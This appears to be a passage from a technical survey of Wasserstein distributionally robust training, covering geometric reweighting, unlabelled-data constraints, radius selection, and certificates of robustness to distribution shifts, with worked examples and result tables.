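Suppose three examples, A, B and C, have losses of 0, 1 and 3 and a probability of 1/3 each. A is linked to B, and B to C. With a step of 0.1 and without the extra term, the flow from A to B is 0.1 × 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.033, and the flow from B to C is 0.1 × 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.067. The new probabilities are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Without the link between B and C, they would be 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, and C would gain no probability despite having the highest loss.

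Liu and colleagues compared this geometric method with standard Wasserstein training and with two methods, based on the KL and χ² divergences, that give more weight to high-loss examples wherever they lie. In the regression test, the shortcut has a strong positive link with the target in 95% of the 10,000 training examples and a weak negative link in the other 5%. In the reversed test, the negative link is much stronger. In the two classification tests, the shortcut agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and always indicates the wrong label in testing.

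| Training | Regression error, majority | Regression error, minority | Regression error, reversed test | Accuracy, 300 synthetic features | Accuracy, coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.339 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 15.3% | 11.6% |
| Standard Wasserstein | 0.339 | 0.877 | 0.890 | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| KL reweighting | 0.370 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 34.0% | 28.7% |
| χ² reweighting | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 64.4% | 42.0% |
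| Geometric Wasserstein | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.496 | 76.7% | 69.6% |

The geometric method greatly reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three tests without using group labels or separate environments, but it also raised error on the majority group by almost half. On coloured MNIST, label noise again limits even a model that reads every digit correctly to about 80% accuracy.

The graph also reduces the effect of bad labels. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the targets of 20 training examples in the regression test, the minority error under KL reweighting rose from 0.713 to 0.879, about the same as with ordinary training. Under the geometric method it rose from 0.492 to 0.537, because isolated examples cannot gain much weight. The minority error stayed near 0.5 with k = 5 or 20 neighbours, but rose to 0.673 with 100, because the graph then joined the majority to the minority too closely. If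 every example is linked to every other and the flow is unlimited, the method reduces to KL reweighting.

The same protection can be harmful when a combination of core feature and shortcut is rare. Probability cannot enter or leave a part of the graph that has no links to the rest, so a small, isolated group of waterbirds on land would keep its original share of the training weight, however high its loss. The 56 such birds in Waterbirds might avoid this, since in pixel space they probably lie close to landbirds on similar land. If the training set held none, no probability could move to them, because a graph of the data excludes realistic images that nobody photographed as well as unrealistic ones.

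In all three tests, the training data included examples in which the shortcut led to the wrong prediction. Liu and colleagues say that generalizing to data entirely off the training manifold needs more information or stronger assumptions, and they leave it to future work.

### Restricting the adversary with unlabelled data

Unlabelled examples can supply some of that information. Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, first show that the standard ball can be far too large. They trained a robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset. As the radius grew, the model's confidence fell to 50% for every patient long before the ball contained the test distribution. The radius that gave the best predictions was about 1% of the distance to that distribution.

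Frogner and colleagues' remedy keeps the Wasserstein ball and adds two constraints. The inputs must follow the distribution of a large unlabelled dataset, and the share of each label must fall within a set range. The adversary can therefore choose only how to label real inputs. They report that, on 14 real datasets, this method often produced useful classifiers and informative guarantees where the standard method produced neither.

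If the unlabelled photographs include waterbirds on land, every distribution the adversary may choose includes them too, but their labels still depend on the transport cost. With the squared ℓ2 distances from the earlier pixel example, the cost between an unlabelled waterbird on land and a labelled waterbird on water is 144, but the cost between the same unlabelled photograph and a labelled landbird on land is only 48. With a small budget, the adversary could label the unlabelled bird a landbird but not a waterbird, and the model would learn from the wrong label. If the cost were low for changes of scenery, the adversary could label it a waterbird but not a landbird.

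## Setting the radius and reading the guarantee

The radius ρ and the penalty γ depend on the units of the transport cost, so the same number can allow large changes to the data under one cost and almost none under another. Most methods for setting the radius account for having too few training examples but not for a shortcut the network learned that no longer predicts the label. A certificate bounds the average loss under every distribution in the ball, but there is little evidence on whether real shifts fall inside the balls used for training.

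### The same number under two costs

As noted earlier, multiplying an encoder's features by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. It also makes every squared distance between features 100 times as large. The table shows how far an adversary moves one feature if the loss originally rises by 1 per unit of that feature and the cost is the squared distance:

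| Setting | Move before rescaling | Move after rescaling, in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| ρ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The move becomes 100 times smaller if γ stays fixed and 10 times smaller if ρ stays fixed. Restoring the original move would require γ = 0.01 or ρ = 25.

The same problem arises with pixels. Storing them on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies a squared distance by 65,025, so γ must be 65,025 times smaller to keep the adversary equally strong. Sinha and colleagues set γ in proportion to the average length of a training image, which would instead make it 255 times larger. Equal values of γ are even less comparable when the costs measure different things, as when Volpi and colleagues used γ = 10,000 for both pixels and features.

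### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

One option is to strengthen the adversary under each cost until accuracy on unaltered images falls by one point, then compare the networks on shifted images. Both costs should also get the same amount of tuning, over a range that suits each. A shared grid of γ from 0.1 to 10 might cover the useful values for one cost and miss them all for the other.

Another option is to set the radius ρ for each cost to the cost of a known shift. With half the squared distance as the cost, the earlier colour shift cost 128 in pixels and 0.005 in the features of an imagined encoder. With these radii, either adversary can recolour every image. But the pixel adversary could instead replace the object in every image, since that costs only 24 in the CIFAR-10 example. The feature adversary could turn a 3 into an 8 in only one image in 800, since that costs 4. The ratio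 between the cost of changing the core feature and the cost of changing the shortcut stays the same whatever the units.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, measure distance in a unit based on the classifier's own errors. For each training image, they find the nearest feature vector that the classifier gets wrong. The unit is the Wasserstein distance from the training features to these vectors. Multiplying the features by 10 multiplies both the unit and all other distances by 10, so distances expressed in this unit do not change.

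However, the unit depends on the classifier. If robust training doubles the distance to the decision boundary, a shift that used to measure one unit now measures half a unit, even if it moves the features just as far.

### Ways to set the radius

The methods differ in how much they use, or leak, about the shift in the final test:

| Method | Data needed | Knowledge of the test shift |
|---|---|---|
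| Covering the true distribution | Training data | None |
| Profile inference | Training data | None |
| Validation on the training distribution | Held-out training data | None |
| Ensemble over γ | Unlabelled test images, one at a time | Only the image being classified |
| Validation on another environment | Labelled data from that environment | Whatever the two settings have in common |
| Validation on the test setting | Labelled data from that setting | Direct |

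The first method is to choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain, with high probability, the distribution that generated the training data. Chen and Paschalidis give a bound in which this radius shrinks slowly as the number of training examples grows, if each example has many dimensions. Halving the radius takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many examples in 10 dimensions, and 2^3,072 times as many for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. The bound also contains unknown constants, and Chen and Paschalidis note that in practice people usually choose the radius by cross-validation.

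As with the choice of cost weights, cross-validation on held-out training data can miss a shortcut. If water still predicts the correct label in that data, a radius that stops the model from relying on water may look too large. Frogner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their best radius was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution.

Validation data from another environment can help if the shortcut works less well there. The final test should then come from a third environment, because otherwise the radius is tuned to the shift being tested. Choosing the radius by worst-group accuracy also requires someone to identify and label the shortcut. This kind of information can improve results considerably, as when a few labelled target images added 9 points to Kim and colleagues' result on CelebA.

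Chen and Paschalidis also consider a test set in which a share q of the examples comes from an outlying distribution. If the distance is unsquared, the distance from the ordinary distribution to this mixture is q times the distance from the ordinary distribution to the outlying one. In their example, the ordinary and outlying distributions are 0.95 apart, so the radius must be at least 0.095 to cover a test set with 10% outliers. To use this rule for a new background, we would have to know how common the background will be and how far it is from the ordinary distribution.

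Volpi and colleagues' ensemble over γ uses the most confident network for each image, but confidence also depends on the scale of a network's weights. If a network gives two classes scores of 1 and 0, its confidence is 73%. Doubling the last layer's weights raises the confidence to 88% without changing the prediction, so the ensemble may choose a network merely because its weights are large.

### Profile inference

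Blanchet and colleagues developed profile inference, a method for choosing a radius that covers the true parameters rather than the true distribution. Every distribution in the ball has its own best-fitting parameters. The method uses the smallest radius at which these include the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

A simple example is estimating a mean when both the loss and the transport cost are squared distances. To make another value the best estimate, the adversary has to move the sample mean to that value. The transport cost is lowest when every example moves by the same amount, and it then equals the squared distance between the old and new sample means. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean is below 3.84/n in 95% of samples of n examples. The radius is therefore 0.038 for 100 examples and 0.00038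 for 10,000.

For logistic regression with an unsquared cost and fixed labels, Chen and Paschalidis give a recipe:

1. Draw random Gaussian vectors with mean zero and the same average products between features as the inputs.
2. Find the length that 95% of these vectors do not exceed.
3. Divide it by √n.

With two independent features of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the length is 2.45, so the radius is 0.245 for 100 examples. If we record both features in units ten times smaller, the distances and the radius grow tenfold, so the method adapts to the units of the cost.

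Wang and colleagues use profile inference to set the radius in READ, their method for trusting directions taken from earlier models. If the true coefficients lie close to a trusted direction, changing the data enough to make those coefficients the best fit has a high transport cost. The radius is then larger, which pulls the new model more strongly towards that direction.

These radii measure sampling error. They shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but the distance to a distribution in which the shortcut has reversed stays the same. The theory behind READ also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, so it does not apply directly to deep networks.

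### What a certificate bounds

Sinha and colleagues provide a certificate, an upper limit on the worst average loss in a ball. They get it by averaging a trained network's surrogate loss over the training examples and adding γρ, as in the duality theorem. With high probability, for every ρ at once,

worst average loss within ρ of the true distribution ≤ γρ + mean surrogate loss + sampling error

The ball here is centred on the distribution that generated the training examples, not on the examples themselves.

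Suppose γ = 2, the mean surrogate loss is 0.3 and the altered examples have an average transport cost of 0.05. Ignoring sampling error, the limit is 0.4 at ρ = 0.05, 0.5 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.3 at ρ = 0.5. The limit at ρ = 0.05 equals the average loss on the altered examples, so it is exact for the training set. At other radii the limit can be too high, and a different γ may give a lower one.

The sampling error is a serious weakness because it grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4.1 before multiplying by further constants, whereas assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues say that their bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave the error term out of their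 plots. The same calculation on a test set needs no error term, but it covers only shifts of that test set.

The limit also applies to the average loss, not the loss on the worst group. A group as small as the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training set, could have an average loss of 33 while the overall average is 0.4.

The computed limit may also be too low if gradient ascent stops at a local maximum. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, extend the approach to ReLU networks by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs, which makes the average loss smooth. They prove that the worst-case loss is no higher with noise than without it. But this is partly because the noisy ball contains fewer distributions, so a lower limit does not by itself mean the classifier is more robust.

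### Certificates in feature space

Under a feature-space cost, the certificate covers shifts that change the encoder's features only slightly. These may include large changes to the pixels, such as a new colour. But if a new background moves the features far enough, it lies outside the ball and the certificate does not cover it.

The certificate can also cover mislabelled data. If the encoder gives waterbirds and landbirds the same features, the certificate covers a dataset in which someone swaps the birds but keeps the old labels. If the swap changes how common each class is, the correctly labelled dataset is infinitely far away, so the certificate does not cover it.

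To turn a feature-space certificate into one for pixels, we need a limit on how fast the features can change as the pixels change. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the features by at most 50, a feature radius of 2 is only guaranteed to cover pixel changes of length up to 2/50 = 0.04. For deep networks, the provable limit is usually very large, so the guaranteed pixel radius is very small.

Mehra and colleagues compute certificates in feature space, where only the last layer matters. For a chosen ρ, they alternate between moving the feature vectors to raise the loss and adjusting γ to keep the average movement within the budget. This takes about a minute for 1,000 examples. Their training method adds the loss on these moved vectors to the usual objective.

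The table shows results for networks trained on digits rotated by 0° and 15°, or on cartoons and sketches from PACS. All use a method that aligns the features of the two training domains. In each cell, the first figure is for training without the robust loss and the second is for training with it. The certified loss is the upper limit on the loss at the measured distance of the test domain.

| Test domain | Accuracy | Measured loss | Certified loss |
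|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 30° | 92.1% → 86.9% | 0.26 → 0.61 | 1.87 → 0.87 |
| Digits rotated by 45° | 65.6% → 54.5% | 1.21 → 1.41 | 3.76 → 1.77 |
| Art | 73.2% → 74.2% | 0.82 → 0.88 | 2.63 → 1.53 |
| Photographs | 91.6% → 89.4% | 0.35 → 0.48 | 2.14 → 1.27 |

Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 2.30 on the ten digits and 1.95 on the seven PACS classes. Without robust training, three of the four certified losses are higher than this, so they guarantee very little. Robust training brings all four below the loss from uniform guessing, but it lowers accuracy on three of the four domains, including an 11-point drop on digits rotated by 45°. So a better certificate can come with lower accuracy on an actual shift.

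### Certificates for image transformations

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) defines the cost by the size of a chosen transformation. For colour shifts, the transformation multiplies each colour channel by a power of 2, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The cost is the length of the vector of exponents. Doubling the red channel alone has a cost of 1, and any change that this transformation cannot produce has an infinite cost.

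The method applies a random colour shift to each image before classifying it. Two images that differ by a small colour shift have similar sets of random versions, so the classifier must have similar average accuracy on both. If the random exponents have a standard deviation of 1, an average shift of 0.2 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and an average shift of 1 by at most 38. These bounds hold regardless of how smooth the network is.

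The strongest guarantee comes from discarding the information that varies. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaling its brightest value to 1. The rescaling cancels any constant that multiplies the channel.

These certificates apply only to the chosen transformation. A new background has infinite transport cost, and so does turning a purely red digit green, because the green channel starts at zero and stays at zero when multiplied. Kumar and colleagues say that fixed distances of this kind may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather.

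### Statistical guarantees for general costs

In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) study how closely robust training on n examples approximates robust training on the whole distribution. Their results cover costs that earlier work did not, such as one that is zero up to a distance δ and then rises. This cost lets an altered image go beyond δ if the loss there is high enough. The results also cover classification methods that combine altered examples with reweighting.

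The bound on the gap between the two worst-case losses has a complexity term and a margin for chance. If the loss is at most 10 and there are 50,000 examples, the probability that the gap in a given direction exceeds the complexity term by more than 0.1 is at most e^−10, or about 0.00005. The complexity term depends on the set of possible models and shrinks with more data only under further conditions.

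Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for feature-space costs. The loss must not change too fast with the input, and beyond δ the cost must grow with the distance between inputs. An encoder that gives the same features to very different images violates the second assumption. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the gap between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from, and doesn't establish whether a new domain lies in the Wasserstein ball.

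### Distances of real shifts

An exact guarantee may not cover the shift that matters. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that its method finds the worst distribution within a certain radius of the training data. But that radius is the distance from the training data to the distribution the method finds, so we cannot tell from the theorem whether a new domain lies within it.

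To check, we would have to measure the distance to real domains under each cost and compare it with the training radius. Mehra and colleagues do part of this with one feature-space cost. In their PACS experiments, the art images and the photographs are about equally far from the cartoons and sketches used for training, yet accuracy on them differs by about 15 points. With the G2DM method, accuracy ranges from 75% to 90% on domains about 1.2 units away. Accuracy is zero on the worst distribution only one unit away, so these real shifts are much milder than the worst case at a similar distance.

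The largest ball Mehra and colleagues use for robust training on PACS has a radius of 0.75 units. Each network has its own unit, so a domain measured at 1.2 units on another network does not necessarily lie outside this ball. Mehra and colleagues do not measure the same domains under competing costs, such as pixel distance.

When these distances are estimated from samples, even two random halves of one dataset are some distance apart, so that distance should serve as a baseline. With an infinite label cost, the distance between the two domains is finite only if they contain each class in the same proportions.

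Waterbirds would allow a simpler check. We could paste each bird onto a second background and average the transport cost over the pairs. This average is the cost of one possible transport plan, so the true distance can't be larger. If the average is below ρ, the distribution of new images is inside the ball. Repeating the calculation with pixel, feature-space and perceptual costs would show which of the balls used in training contain the change of background.
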